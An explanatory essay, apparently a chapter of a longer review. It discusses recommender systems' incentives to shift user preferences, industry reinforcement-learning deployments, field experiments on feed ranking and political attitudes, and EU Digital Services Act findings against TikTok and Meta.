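In this model, only recommendations change people. If a user instead changed her mind after talking to a friend, a recommender rewarded for p(t)·p(0) would have an incentive to change it back. Krueger and colleagues note in a footnote that having no incentive to change preferences is different from having an incentive to preserve them. They often prefer that a system have no incentive to change preferences, because people should be free to respond to good arguments and evidence.

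### Which changes does the user want?

The random feed that Carroll and colleagues use as a second standard at least lets people change. They use random lists to approximate how preferences would develop in someone who could see all content and choose freely. But in their simulation, the random feed also moved users, towards the region opposite the one the trained policies favored. On a real platform, a random feed would also reflect whatever creators upload most. If 70 percent of political posts came from one side, the "natural" shift would include the effect of that imbalance.

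Ashton and Franklin (2022) argue in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* that no such standard can identify manipulation, because people welcome some of the changes a recommender causes. One of them dislikes mushrooms but wishes he liked them. He would be grateful for a feed of recipes that won him over, even though it would shift his preferences far from both standards above.

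One proposal is for recommenders to learn meta-preferences, which are preferences about one's own preferences. Someone with a guilty pleasure, for example, may enjoy a film but wish he didn't. People also care about how their preferences change. They may be happy to acquire a taste through learning but object to acquiring the same taste through a company's efforts. A platform could describe the likely effect of a recommendation and ask for consent, much as film ratings warn viewers about content. It could also show a user what it has inferred about her, such as a liking for 1970s musicals, and let her reject it.

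This criticism seems right about the goal, but the proposal needs most of the methods it criticizes. A platform must predict a change before it can ask users to consent to it, and Carroll and colleagues try to make such predictions. People may also answer inaccurately, and few would read a warning before every 20-second clip. A more practical version might occasionally ask about whole topics.

Ashton and Franklin acknowledge that meta-preferences, though more stable than ordinary preferences, can change, so a recommender that needed approval could gain by changing what people approve of. It therefore matters when the platform asks. A man who finds political quarrels tiresome might refuse to become a keen follower of them, but be glad of the interest once he has it. Asking him beforehand at least keeps the feed from influencing his answer, but a rule of always asking first would also prevent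 some changes that people can appreciate only in hindsight.

### Reinforcement learning on real platforms

How much these incentives matter today depends partly on whether platforms train their models for long-term outcomes. De Pasquale and colleagues consider reinforcement learning for recommendation "largely experimental", and industry papers from 2025 and 2026 partly support that view.

Reinforcement learning is hard to use in recommenders because feedback is sparse, it is unclear what to reward, the infrastructure is demanding, and tests on recorded data are unreliable, according to Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues (2026) in *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction*. Their system, developed at the Russian company VK, aims to maximize likes and listening time over a whole session of recommended music. They evaluated it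 on recorded data and with a model of user reactions. They also note that two deployed systems, OneRec and OxygenREC, use reinforcement learning to train the recommender to agree with an existing ranking model instead of maximizing long-term reward. A recommender that uses reinforcement learning therefore may not be optimizing for the long term.

Other companies have tested long-horizon systems on many people. *RecoMind* (2025) reports a test with 40 million users of a video platform that compared a policy optimizing the whole session with one optimizing a single step. The session policy increased the number of videos watched by 8.85 percent and the number watched for at least ten seconds by 15.81 percent. *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) describes a method with a longer horizon, based on the long-run value of the relationship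 between a viewer and a creator. The Chinese company Kuaishou tried the method on a fifth of the users of its short-video feed in late 2024, and weekly retention rose by 0.021 percent.

Many of these systems can therefore still fairly be called experimental, but the experiments run on live feeds with tens of millions of users. We can't tell from either result whether the new policies found better videos for viewers or made viewers easier to please.

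A platform can also pursue long-run goals without reinforcement learning, by changing what an ordinary model predicts. Pinterest, where users save images called pins, does this on its home feed, related pins, search and notifications, according to Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*. They consider full reinforcement learning difficult to deploy. Instead, they give a pin credit for what the user does later in the session, with less credit for later actions:

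credit = w₁ + γw₂ + γ²w₃ + …,

where wₖ is the value of the k-th action after the pin, such as a save or a download. With γ = 0.9, a pin followed by two ordinary views and then a save worth 1 gets a credit of 0.81. An earlier Pinterest test, described in *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025), trained recommendations on whether people returned to pins they had saved. It ran for two months with about 12 million users in each group and raised clicks on revisited pins by roughly 1 percent.

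A ranking model trained on such credit has a longer horizon than one that predicts the next click, even though an engineer would describe both as ordinary supervised learning. Someone who asks only whether a platform uses reinforcement learning would miss this difference.

Wang and colleagues chose their signals using evidence they describe as observational. Light browsing across many topics was associated with less activity in the following weeks, after accounting for how much people had seen, while saves and deeper exploration were associated with more. People also returned about 2.2 hours sooner after sessions longer than five minutes than after shorter ones. A pin that gave someone a good idea for her kitchen and a pin that left her dissatisfied with her kitchen could both lead to a long session and a quick return, and both would receive credit.

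## What field experiments have measured

A ranking model can gain by changing its users only if its rankings do change them. In the simulations, this effect and its size were assumptions. Experiments on real people can measure it, and so far they have found large effects on what people click and small or undetectable effects on their political attitudes.

### How far position moves clicks

Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, propose a measure of how much a platform can change what people do. Let z(u) be the present behavior of participant u, and z_f(u) her behavior if the platform adopted ranking f instead. Performative power is

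P = sup_f (1/|U|) Σᵤ E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))],

where U is the set of participants, dist is the distance between two behaviors, and "sup" picks out the available ranking with the largest average change.

Suppose three viewers watch 10, 20 and 30 minutes of prank clips a day. Under one alternative ranking they would watch 14, 20 and 32 minutes, an average change of 2 minutes per viewer. Under another they would watch 2, 28 and 30 minutes, an average change of 5.3 minutes per viewer, although average viewing would stay at 20. If the platform has only these two alternatives, its performative power over this behavior is the larger average change, 5.3 minutes. The participants can also be creators, in which case z describes the length or topic of their videos.

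Hardt and colleagues prove that a platform with low performative power gains almost nothing from steering people, compared with fitting its model to the data it already has. In their theoretical market, performative power is highest for a monopoly that personalizes its decisions and can be zero when two firms offer interchangeable services.

Nobody can observe one person under two rankings at the same time, so an experiment has to compare group averages. The difference between the averages gives a lower bound on performative power, because changes in opposite directions cancel out, as they did for the three viewers.

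Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt measured such a bound for online search in *An engine not a camera* (2024). Their browser extension, Powermeter, ran on 85 volunteers' computers from September 2023 to January 2024. At each search on Google or Bing, it randomly left the page unchanged, swapped two of the top three results, or hid advertisements and shopping boxes. The volunteers produced 45,625 usable clicks, nearly all on Google.

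Google's top result normally received 43 percent of clicks. When the extension swapped it with the second result, its share fell to 24 percent, a loss of more than two fifths. Moving it to third place lowered its share by 27 percentage points. Google's performative power over clicks on that result is therefore at least 0.27. Other items on the page add to the effect. For searches that normally bring up a shopping box, the box, the advertisements and a demotion by one place together reduced the top result's clicks by 66 percent.

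Whichever result the extension put first received the most clicks on average. Retraining a model on those clicks would therefore reinforce almost any order it had used. Relevance still mattered, because the result Google had ranked first got more clicks in first place than the second or third result did when moved there.

The volunteers were people the researchers knew and trusted, so they may not be typical. A search also differs from a feed because the user arrives with a question and wants a link to click. Most importantly, each rearrangement lasted for one search, and the researchers assumed that it did not affect the person's behavior in the next one. The experiment therefore measured immediate reactions (g), not lasting changes in the user (f).

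### Turning the algorithm off, and turning it on

Political attitudes are part of the user's state, so an experiment on them has to last longer and survey users. In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) worked with Meta during the 2020 American election to randomly assign consenting Facebook and Instagram users to either the usual algorithmic feed or a chronological one for three months.

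Guess and colleagues found that the chronological feed substantially reduced the time people spent on both platforms. People also saw more political content and more untrustworthy content on both platforms, and less uncivil content on Facebook. The researchers had hypothesized that a chronological feed would reduce polarization over political issues, according to Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*. They detected no effect on issue polarization or on affective polarization, the tendency to like one's own party and dislike the other. Related experiments with Meta that removed reshared posts or showed fewer posts from like-minded sources also left attitudes unchanged.

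In September 2024, five social scientists disputed part of this work in a letter to *Science*, *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (recounted in Jackson 2024, *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures*). Meta had temporarily changed Facebook's ranking around the election to slow false claims of voter fraud, and the 2023 paper did not account for these changes. The letter shows that they reduced misinformation in the control group, which was using the algorithmic feed.

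Suppose that 3 in 100 posts in a chronological feed are untrustworthy, compared with 2.5 in the ordinary algorithmic feed and 2 under the emergency measures. The experiment would then show that a chronological feed raises exposure by 50 percent, when the increase over the ordinary feed is only 20 percent. The criticism therefore weakens the claim that Facebook's ordinary algorithm protects people from misinformation. It is less clear how the criticism affects the findings on attitudes. The two groups differed more than usual in how much misinformation they saw, and their attitudes still did not diverge. But if the ordinary algorithm polarizes people by promoting inflammatory posts, the emergency measures may have suppressed the effect the researchers were looking for.

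An experiment that turns an algorithm off can also miss an effect that has already happened. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested this possibility in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, without X's cooperation. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned American users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed and paid them to keep it for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 people who completed the final survey, 1,206 had been using the chronological feed beforehand and 3,759 the algorithmic one. Some people in each group had to switch, so the researchers could measure the effect of turning the algorithm on separately from the effect of turning it off.

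| Outcome, in standard deviations | Algorithm turned on | Algorithm turned off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 (not significant) |
| Conservative views on policy and current news | +0.12 | +0.02 (not significant) |
| Partisanship and affective polarization | 0.00 (not significant) | 0.00 (not significant) |

People who switched to the algorithm were 5.5 percentage points more likely than those who stayed on the chronological feed to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to have a positive view of the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky. Turning the algorithm off did not move views in the opposite direction. That comparison had three times as many participants, so a shortage of participants can't explain the result.

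Gauthier and colleagues favor an explanation based on the accounts people follow. The algorithm showed users more posts by conservative activists, and some users began to follow them. By the end of the experiment, the chronological feeds of people who had switched to the algorithm would have contained 60 percent more posts by conservative accounts, roughly 24 percent of all posts instead of 15. Users who then went back to the chronological feed would still follow those accounts and see their posts. This persistence would also help explain why turning the algorithm off on Facebook and Instagram had no visible effect, since most users had by then been on it for years.

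However, no participant turned the algorithm on and later turned it off again, so the persistence is an inference from the accounts participants followed. The people who started with the chronological feed had chosen it over X's default, and they were slightly older and more often had a college degree. Adjusting for such differences did not remove the asymmetry, but people who want control over their feed may also react differently to losing it. The effects appeared mainly among Republicans and independents, though the sample was too small to be sure of this. X has since replaced the model, so the direction of the effect may have changed.

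### Changing which political posts people see

Switching to a chronological feed changes many things at once, and some of those changes may cancel each other out. On Facebook, it brought more untrustworthy posts but fewer uncivil ones. Other experiments keep the platform's algorithm and alter one kind of content in the feed.

In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment on X with 1,256 Democrats and Republicans in the summer of 2024. A browser extension sent each participant's feed to a language model, which scored political posts for eight attitudes, including hatred of the other party, support for partisan violence and opposition to bipartisan cooperation. Posts that expressed at least four of these attitudes counted as hostile and made up about a tenth of the average feed. After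 three days without changes, the extension spent seven days moving hostile posts down for some participants and adding them higher up for others. Control groups kept their normal feeds.

The preprint *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024) reports feelings toward the other party on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Participants who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.11 degrees warmer than their control group, and those who saw more ended up 2.48 degrees colder. In short surveys inside the feed, also scored out of 100, anger was about 5 points lower with fewer hostile posts and about 5 points higher with more. The effects on anger had faded by the final survey. Any effects on engagement were too small to detect, and three quarters of participants noticed no change in their experience of X.

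The symmetry makes a chance result less likely, but the effects are imprecise. The 95 percent confidence interval for the warming runs from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees, so it includes both a negligible effect and one twice the estimate. The study also excluded people whose feeds had less than 5 percent political content, such as those who see mostly sport or recipes.

In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of rankings for much longer. They assigned 9,386 Americans to a control group or to one of five rankings, which altered the participants' desktop feeds on Facebook, Reddit and X from September 2024 to February 2025. One ranking promoted posts that showed compassion, curiosity or reasoning, and a second also demoted insults and outrage. A third replaced some political content with posts that challenged party stereotypes, for example by showing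 a liberal figure taking a conservative position. A fourth favored political posts that a language model expected both parties to value, and a fifth added items from 95 credible news sources.

Taken together, the five rankings reduced affective polarization by 0.027 standard deviations. Participants became warmer toward the other party and cooler toward their own, narrowing the gap by 1.5 degrees. Two rankings had significant effects individually, the one that also demoted outrage (0.042 standard deviations) and the one that added news (0.044). The rankings did not measurably change support for partisan violence, news knowledge or well-being. Participants spent slightly less time on Facebook and Reddit and slightly more on X, with every change below half a minute a day. They also reported slightly worse experiences.

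The main result is close to the limit of what such a study can detect. If the ten outcomes were independent and no ranking had any effect, testing each outcome at the 5 percent level would give about a 40 percent chance of at least one false positive. The estimated effects of all five rankings were in the same direction, which is reassuring, but the rankings share a control group, so these are not five separate confirmations. Stray and colleagues compare their 1.5 degrees with the 2.1 degrees found by Piccardi and colleagues. The 2.1 degrees measures only warmth toward the other party, whereas the 1.5 degrees measures a gap between two ratings, so the difference between the experiments is greater than it looks.

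Video recommendations have shifted people's views even less. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments with nearly 9,000 people on a site built to resemble YouTube. The researchers arranged the recommendations to create filter bubbles, in which people see only one side, and rabbit holes, in which the videos become steadily more extreme. More partisan recommendations had no detectable polarizing effect. Participants watched for an average of 23 minutes before answering the survey, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*.

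### Why the results differ

| Experiment | What changed | Length | Effect on attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues | Algorithm off, Facebook and Instagram | 3 months | None detected |
| Gauthier and colleagues | Algorithm on, X | 7 weeks | 0.12 SD more conservative, no change in polarization |
| Gauthier and colleagues | Algorithm off, X | 7 weeks | None detected |
| Piccardi and colleagues | Hostile posts moved down or up, X | 7 days | 2.1 degrees warmer or 2.5 degrees colder toward the other party |
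| Stray and colleagues | Five new rankings, three platforms | 6 months | 0.027 SD less polarization |
| Liu and colleagues | Slanted video recommendations | 23 minutes | None detected |

Length of exposure matters most when interpreting the YouTube result. In the earlier one-user model, a weak pull took about a thousand items to have a clear effect and would not be noticeable after a handful of videos. The experiment is good evidence that one evening of bad recommendations does not radicalize an ordinary viewer, but it provides little evidence about the effects of years of them.

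The effect did not keep growing at the same rate with longer exposure. If a calmer feed warmed people by two degrees every week, six months would have warmed them by about fifty. Attitudes may settle at a new level, as they do in the models where a user's original opinion keeps pulling her back. Stray and colleagues suspect that they measured this level, because users generally take about three months to adjust to a change in ranking. Their intervention was also weaker in one respect, because it did not change what people saw on their phones, where most social media use takes place. Piccardi and colleagues, by contrast, had asked participants to use X only through its website, where they hid most hostile posts.

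The outcomes also differ. X's algorithm changed people's opinions about current events but not their feelings about the two parties. Moving hostile posts did change those feelings. These results make sense if people respond to the content they see. A feed with more conservative posts gives them arguments about Ukraine or immigration, and a feed with fewer insults gives them less reason to dislike their opponents. An experiment that measured only one of these outcomes could find no political effect from ranking. The Twitter experiment by Milli and colleagues measured a different outcome, readers' immediate reactions to posts.

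Users' own choices may cause some of what people blame on ranking. Manoel Ribeiro, a co-author of a 2024 study of YouTube, wrote that someone who followed its recommendations at random would probably see less radical content than users typically do (reported in Brown, 2024, *YouTube Algorithm Steers People Away From Radical Content*). On this account, people with extreme tastes look for extreme videos, and the recommender steers them back toward ordinary ones. The comparison is useful because some studies find radical videos in people's histories and assume that the algorithm put them there. But it doesn't account for how users acquired their tastes, which an earlier version of the feed may have helped form.

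Random assignment deals with this problem for changes that occur during an experiment. X users chose for themselves whether to follow conservative activists, but more of them did so in the group randomly assigned to the algorithm. The ranking had its effect by influencing what users chose, so users' choices cannot be an alternative explanation for the difference between the groups.

These shifts in attitude are all small. If attitudes follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.027 standard deviations means that a randomly chosen person with a new ranking would be less polarized than a randomly chosen person in the control group about 50.8 percent of the time. For the conservative shift on X, the corresponding figure is 53.4 percent. A shift that size would be hard to notice in any one person. It could matter in a close election if it affected votes, but the experiment did not measure votes.

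### What stays fixed when one feed changes

In each of these experiments, the researchers changed some users' feeds and left the rest of the platform alone. A treated user's reactions still entered her history, so the fast part of the loop kept running. But her friends posted what they would have posted anyway. Creators had no reason to write differently for a few thousand scattered readers, who were also too few to alter a model trained on everyone's data.

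A simple formula shows what this leaves out. Let dᵢ be 1 if user i has the new ranking and 0 if she does not, let D be the share of all users who have it, and let her polarization be

yᵢ = a + b·dᵢ + c·D.

The number a is her polarization when nobody has the new ranking, b is the effect of the new ranking in her own feed, and c is the effect of it in everyone else's. A platform that introduces the ranking for all users changes polarization by b + c. A user-level experiment compares people with dᵢ = 1 to people with dᵢ = 0 on the same platform. Both groups experience the same D, so c cancels out and the experiment measures only b.

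Suppose b is −0.03, so the experiment measures an effect of −0.03. If c is −0.05, the full effect, b + c, is −0.08, almost three times the measured one. If c is +0.02, the full effect is only −0.01. A bigger sample would not reveal c. Even if the platform gave the new ranking to half of its users, both groups would receive half of c, and the difference between them would still be −0.03.

Stray and colleagues acknowledge that their design cannot estimate these wider effects, but they expect them to be favorable. Related experiments found that less polarized users like and share posts that are less polarizing, which their friends would then see. Politicians and journalists might also write more constructively if constructive posts reached more readers, though creators may instead learn to imitate whatever the classifier rewards. For example, a political party could present an attack as a personal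 story and score well for compassion. Facebook's tests before its 2018 change could not detect this kind of response either.

The same limitation applies to evidence that ranking is harmless. An experiment may find that turning off the algorithm for some users has no effect, but those users still live among people whose feeds, posts and conversations the algorithm has shaped. The result shows that b is small on that platform at that time, but it does not measure c or the platform's performative power over creators.

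### Randomizing communities and creators

To measure c, an experiment has to vary D. Experiments usually do this by dividing a social network into communities with few connections between them, such as towns or language groups, and giving everyone in a community the same ranking, so that people who get the new ranking also have friends who get it. Communities are never completely separate. If a fifth of people's contacts are outside their own community, and half of those outside contacts have the new ranking, then 90 percent of a treated user's contacts are treated, compared with 10 percent of an untreated user's. The difference between the two groups is then b + 0.8c. With b = −0.03 and c = −0.05, that is −0.07, which is much closer to the full effect of −0.08 than b alone is.

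The main cost is statistical. Members of a community resemble each other, so a hundred of them provide less information than a hundred strangers. The required sample grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)·ρ,

where m is the size of each community and ρ measures how alike its members are, from 0 to 1. For communities of 100 people with ρ = 0.05, the factor is about 6. An ordinary experiment needs some 35,000 people to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of 0.03 standard deviations, if it has no earlier survey answers to reduce the noise. Randomizing communities would raise this to more than 200,000. If wider effects brought the total to 0.08, about 29,000 would be enough, but nobody knows this in advance.

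User-level experiments are already expensive. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Center for Human-Compatible AI, 2024), the competition's call for entries, put the cost of recruiting and paying participants at about $50,000 per ranking. Each ranking ended up with roughly 1,400 users, or about $36 per user. At that rate, an experiment with 200,000 users would cost more than $7 million. In a lecture on the same project, also titled *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Budak (2026) says that engineering content filters and coordinating many institutions were also difficult.

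Even with more money, a browser extension would work only for people who install it, and a community where 2 percent of members did so would still be almost entirely untreated. In practice, the platform would have to change the ranking, including for people who never agreed to take part in research. Outside researchers would then depend on the company, as the 2020 studies depended on Meta. Even with the company's help, retraining would not differ between groups of communities unless each group had its own copy of the model, trained only on that group's data.

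An experiment on creators would randomize the incentive instead. A platform could give civil posts from half of its creators a ranking bonus, apply it for every viewer, and observe whether those creators become more civil than the others. This would measure how creators respond, which a test on viewers leaves out. But creators compete for the same attention, so the experiment would exaggerate how much a creator gains from a bonus that everyone receives, and perhaps also how strongly creators would respond to it. For example, if two creators have 50 views each and a bonus moves ten views from one to the other, the comparison shows an advantage of 20 views, but neither would have gained any if both had received the bonus. The experiment would also need to last long enough for people to change their habits, and a few very popular accounts could dominate the result.

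An easier option is to switch a whole platform between two rankings every week and compare the weeks. Everyone, including friends and creators, then has the same ranking at the same time. But this works only if the effects of one week disappear before the next begins. If users keep following the accounts they found under the first ranking, as they seem to have done on X, part of the first week's effect carries over into the second, and the difference between the rankings looks smaller than it is.

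## Regulators as a further layer of control

Most of these larger experiments need the platform's cooperation, and a company has little reason to run one whose results might count against it. A regulator can demand information from the company and eventually fine it. In a control diagram, the regulator sits one level above the platform, and its controlled process is the company, including the team that sets the ranking weights. Its control actions are rules, orders and fines, and its feedback comes from risk assessments, audits and access to data. Tran relied on such a layer in the TikTok study by addressing its constraints to the Vietnamese government.

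The European Union has gone furthest in building this layer, through the Digital Services Act (DSA), adopted in 2022. The European Commission, the EU's executive, supervises the largest platforms. In 2026 it issued three preliminary findings about ranked feeds and the features around them. After a preliminary finding, the company can inspect the evidence and reply. Only a later decision can establish a breach or impose a fine of up to 6 percent of the company's worldwide annual turnover.

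### What the law asks of a platform

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) places its strictest duties on services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. TikTok has about 170 million, according to *Just One More Video…* (Lievens, Shala and Verdoodt, Verfassungsblog, 2026). Article 34 requires these services to assess every year the "systemic risks" that arise from their design, functioning or use. These risks include illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections and public debate, as well as serious harm to users' physical and mental well-being. The assessment must consider how the recommender contributes to them. Article 35 requires the services to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks, which can include changing the recommender. They must also undergo independent audits, according to *TikTok under the DSA* (2026).

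These duties concern the service as a whole. A company that removed every illegal post within a minute could still breach Article 34 if it never examined how its ranking affected teenagers. The assessment the article requires resembles the first step of STPA, in which an analyst names losses and hazards, except that the company under supervision does the analysis.

Companies have used this freedom differently. *How Have Platforms Addressed Addictive Design Under the DSA* (Isola, 2026) compares their risk reports from 2023 to 2025. Meta does not treat well-being as a separate risk area in its reports on Facebook and Instagram, on the grounds that any of the other risks can affect health. TikTok listed ten risks in its 2023 report and did not mention excessive use. It added a category for online well-being in 2024, after the Commission opened an investigation.

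### Two findings on addictive design

In *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (6 February 2026), the Commission alleges that infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and a highly personalized recommender keep rewarding users with new content. This feeds the urge to scroll and puts the brain on "autopilot", which may lead to compulsive use. The Commission considers TikTok's risk assessment inadequate because it disregarded how long minors use the app at night and how often people open it. It also considers the safeguards ineffective because users can easily dismiss the screen-time tools (as one of Tran's interviewees did) and parental controls take time and skill to set up.

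The Commission wants TikTok to disable infinite scroll over time, introduce effective screen-time breaks, including at night, and change its recommender. According to Computer Weekly, TikTok called the findings a "categorically false and entirely meritless depiction" of its platform.

The Commission made similar allegations against Meta on 10 July, in *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach*. According to the Commission, Meta disregarded information about minors' use at night and about how optimizing formats such as reels and stories could lead to compulsive use. Here too, users can easily dismiss the time-management tools, even those that Meta switches on by default for teenagers. The remedies include turning off autoplay and infinite scroll by default, introducing effective breaks, and making the recommender "less engagement-oriented". Meta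 disputes the allegations, according to TechCentral.ie's *Meta bows to EU pressure, pledges two-click reporting of illegal content*.

Most of these remedies would change the interface but not the scoring formula. The demand for a less engagement-oriented recommender does apply to the ranking objective, but the announcement gives no method for measuring compliance.

### The rabbit hole as a closed loop

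The third finding, also about TikTok, concerns the ranking itself. In *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's ‘For You' feed in breach*, published on 6 November, the Commission describes a "rabbit hole effect" in which the more a user interacts with a type of content, the more of it the feed recommends. Society for Computers & Law's *TikTok's ‘For You' feed under scrutiny* gives the example of someone who repeatedly watches or likes weight-loss videos. The system treats this as a sign of interest and recommends more of them. The Commission believes such repetition can increase sadness or anxiety and worsen eating disorders.

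A hypothetical example shows how quickly such a loop can work. Suppose sad videos make up 5 percent of a user's feed, and she watches each one 1.5 times as long as any other video. If the feed divides each new batch between sad and other videos in proportion to her watch time for each kind, the ratio of sad videos to others grows by half with every batch. Sad videos make up 29 percent of her feed after five batches and 75 percent after ten.

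A moderator who checked each of these videos separately might find nothing wrong with any of them. The Commission's investigators chose videos that were legal and within TikTok's own rules, Martin (2026) reports in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'*. Officials cited trends such as "what I eat in a day", which can look harmless in a single video but do damage through repetition.

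TikTok does have "dispersion" models, which are meant to avoid recommending a series of similar videos on themes that may become a problem when viewed repeatedly. But part of TikTok's evidence for its remaining level of risk is the number of videos it removed for breaking its rules on self-harm and dangerous challenges. Isola (2026) points out in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* that dispersion deals with videos that do not break the rules, so removal figures cannot show whether a user keeps getting videos on the same theme.

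In the Commission's provisional view, these safeguards fail because dispersion does not reduce repetition enough, refreshing the feed helps only briefly, and the "not interested" button stops working after a while, since viewing time carries more weight. In the model above, if tapping the button halved the ratio of sad videos to others once, two more batches would more than undo the effect. If dispersion dropped a quarter of the sad videos from every batch, it would slow the loop but not stop it. The ratio would still grow by an eighth each time, and the feed would reach 75 percent sad videos after about 34 batches instead of ten.

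The Commission wants TikTok to rely more on what users explicitly ask for, stop using viewing time as a signal, make the controls easier to find, and test the algorithm regularly. Dropping viewing time would stop the growth in the model, but only if the user did not also like sad videos more often than other videos. TikTok responded that the Commission's statements "are fundamentally inaccurate and distort our platform's architecture" and that it gives users direct control over what they see, according to Cybernews' *EU finds TikTok's recommendation algorithm in breach of DSA*.

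The DSA already obliges TikTok to offer a feed without personalization. *Nyúlüregbe ránt a TikTok* (2026), a Hungarian report in Világgazdaság based on Politico's coverage, cites an official who said that only 0.2 percent of TikTok's users choose it. The others may prefer the personalized feed, or few of them may know about the alternative. Either way, an opt-out that so few people use can do little to weaken the loop.

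### Years between the feed and the finding

The Commission opened its TikTok case on 19 February 2024, IT-Online reports, and its Meta case on 16 May of that year. In its case against X, which led to the first fine under the DSA in December 2025, the Commission took about 17 months to go from preliminary finding to final decision, Morgan notes in Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026). The last column shows when the Commission would decide the other cases at the same pace.

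| Preliminary finding | Time since the case opened | Final decision at X's pace |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok, addictive design | 24 months | July 2027 |
| Facebook and Instagram, addictive design | 26 months | December 2027 |
| TikTok, rabbit holes | 33 months | April 2028 |

Court appeals could add years. Platforms retrain their ranking models over days or weeks. Even a feed that got a new model only once a month would go through 33 before the third finding, and by then the evidence may be about a feed that no longer exists. Articles 34 and 35 apply to whichever version is running, so a company cannot escape them by replacing its model. The delay would be worse if the law regulated particular models.

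A preliminary finding can also have effects before any decision. Morgan sees it mainly as an opening move in a negotiation, in which a company may offer binding commitments to avoid years of litigation. Meta has done this in a separate case about reporting illegal content. After the Commission issued a preliminary finding in October 2025, Meta promised in late 2026 to cut the reporting procedure to two clicks. It has four months to do so, after which the Commission will close that case without a fine. The addictive-design case against Meta was still open at that point. According to Világgazdaság, TikTok had faced five accusations under the DSA by November but had not been fined.

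Negotiation is faster, but Morgan objects that it takes place largely behind closed doors. It also works best for changes outsiders can verify. Anyone can count the clicks it takes to report a post, but checking a promise to make a recommender less engagement-oriented would require continued access to the company's internal data.

### Whose measurements, and how much is too much?

Much of the Commission's routine feedback comes from the companies it supervises. TikTok's 2025 report rates all "online engagement risks" together, with severity at "Medium-High" before safeguards and the remaining risk at "Medium" after them. Isola found little in it about what users saw after a first video or how often similar ones followed. The report also measures the user controls by how many people adopt them, and a regulator cannot tell from that whether the controls change anyone's feed.

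An investigation gives the Commission more evidence. In the rabbit-hole case it obtained internal documents and data, and analyzed about 20,000 videos with the help of psychologists, psychiatrists and experts in system design. Officials told reporters that they had enough information without the exact algorithm. They keep their testing methods secret so that platforms cannot tune their systems to the test. This is sensible, but it also prevents independent researchers from checking the results. The Commission has also accused both Meta and TikTok, again provisionally, of failing to give those researchers proper access to data, according to heise online's *EU Commission Accuses Meta of Insufficient Complaint Reporting Systems*.

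Better measurements would still not settle how much repetition is too much, a question that Tran's analysis left to experts. In its report, TikTok gives no limit and says only that it adjusts its tolerance for risk to the latest information. The Commission gave no number in its November announcement either. One official spoke of chains of "hundreds or even thousands" of videos, so people could still disagree about whether a chain of 30 is too long.

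Morgan considers this a legal weakness as well as a scientific one. A public authority may punish a company only under a rule clear enough for the company to have known what the rule required, and the DSA does not mention autoplay, infinite scroll or engagement optimization. Article 35 allows the Commission to publish guidelines on particular risks after a public consultation, and Morgan thinks it should have done so before demanding specific design changes.

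The objection is weaker where children are concerned. In July 2025 the Commission published guidelines under Article 28 that tell platforms to turn off autoplay for minors by default and to protect them from endless scrolling. Lievens and colleagues note that the guidelines encourage platforms to extend such measures to everyone, but the guidelines don't tell platforms to do so for adults.

A precise limit would also have drawbacks. If a rule allowed at most four similar videos in a row, a platform could show four, insert a different one and repeat, keeping 80 percent of the feed on one theme. A limit on the share of similar videos over a week would be harder to evade, but someone would still have to define "similar" and justify the percentage.

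The Commission's KIDS Act, proposed in September 2026, would instead restrict the signals by forbidding platforms to rely solely on engagement when they recommend content to children. The word "solely" creates the same loophole as in Tran's constraints.

In the United States, the documented outcomes of 2026 are mostly settlements, which can change a product but don't decide whether the law forbids a way of ranking. Morgan mentions that US courts had recently found Meta and TikTok liable for addictive design, but names no case and does not say whether ranking played a part. In August, Meta agreed to pay nearly $16.7 billion to settle a lawsuit in which most US states accused it of deliberately designing features that hooked children and of concealing research on the harm, according to TechCentral.ie. TikTok reached a settlement in Alabama, which Commission officials said dealt with the recommender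 in less depth than their own case.

### Experiments inside the companies

A regulator could also learn what a feed does to people from experiments inside the company. Knott, Hannah and colleagues proposed this in *Responsible AI for Social Media Governance* (2021), written for the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence, an international body with member governments. Of the studies they reviewed from outside the platforms, some reported significant harm, some a small effect and some none. They attributed the disagreement to the studies' methods, none of which properly tested whether the recommender had caused the outcome.

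Companies already test versions of a recommender on different groups of users, mainly to measure engagement. Knott and colleagues proposed that governments work with a company to measure other outcomes in these experiments, particularly changes in users' relationship to harmful content. The government would learn about the algorithm's effects without seeing its code or anyone's personal data. The New Zealand government invited one company to take part in a pilot, which would focus on terrorist and violent extremist content because companies and governments were already working together on it. For other harms, the proposal would let communities in each country define what counts as harmful, and give the most say to the communities that suffer most from it.

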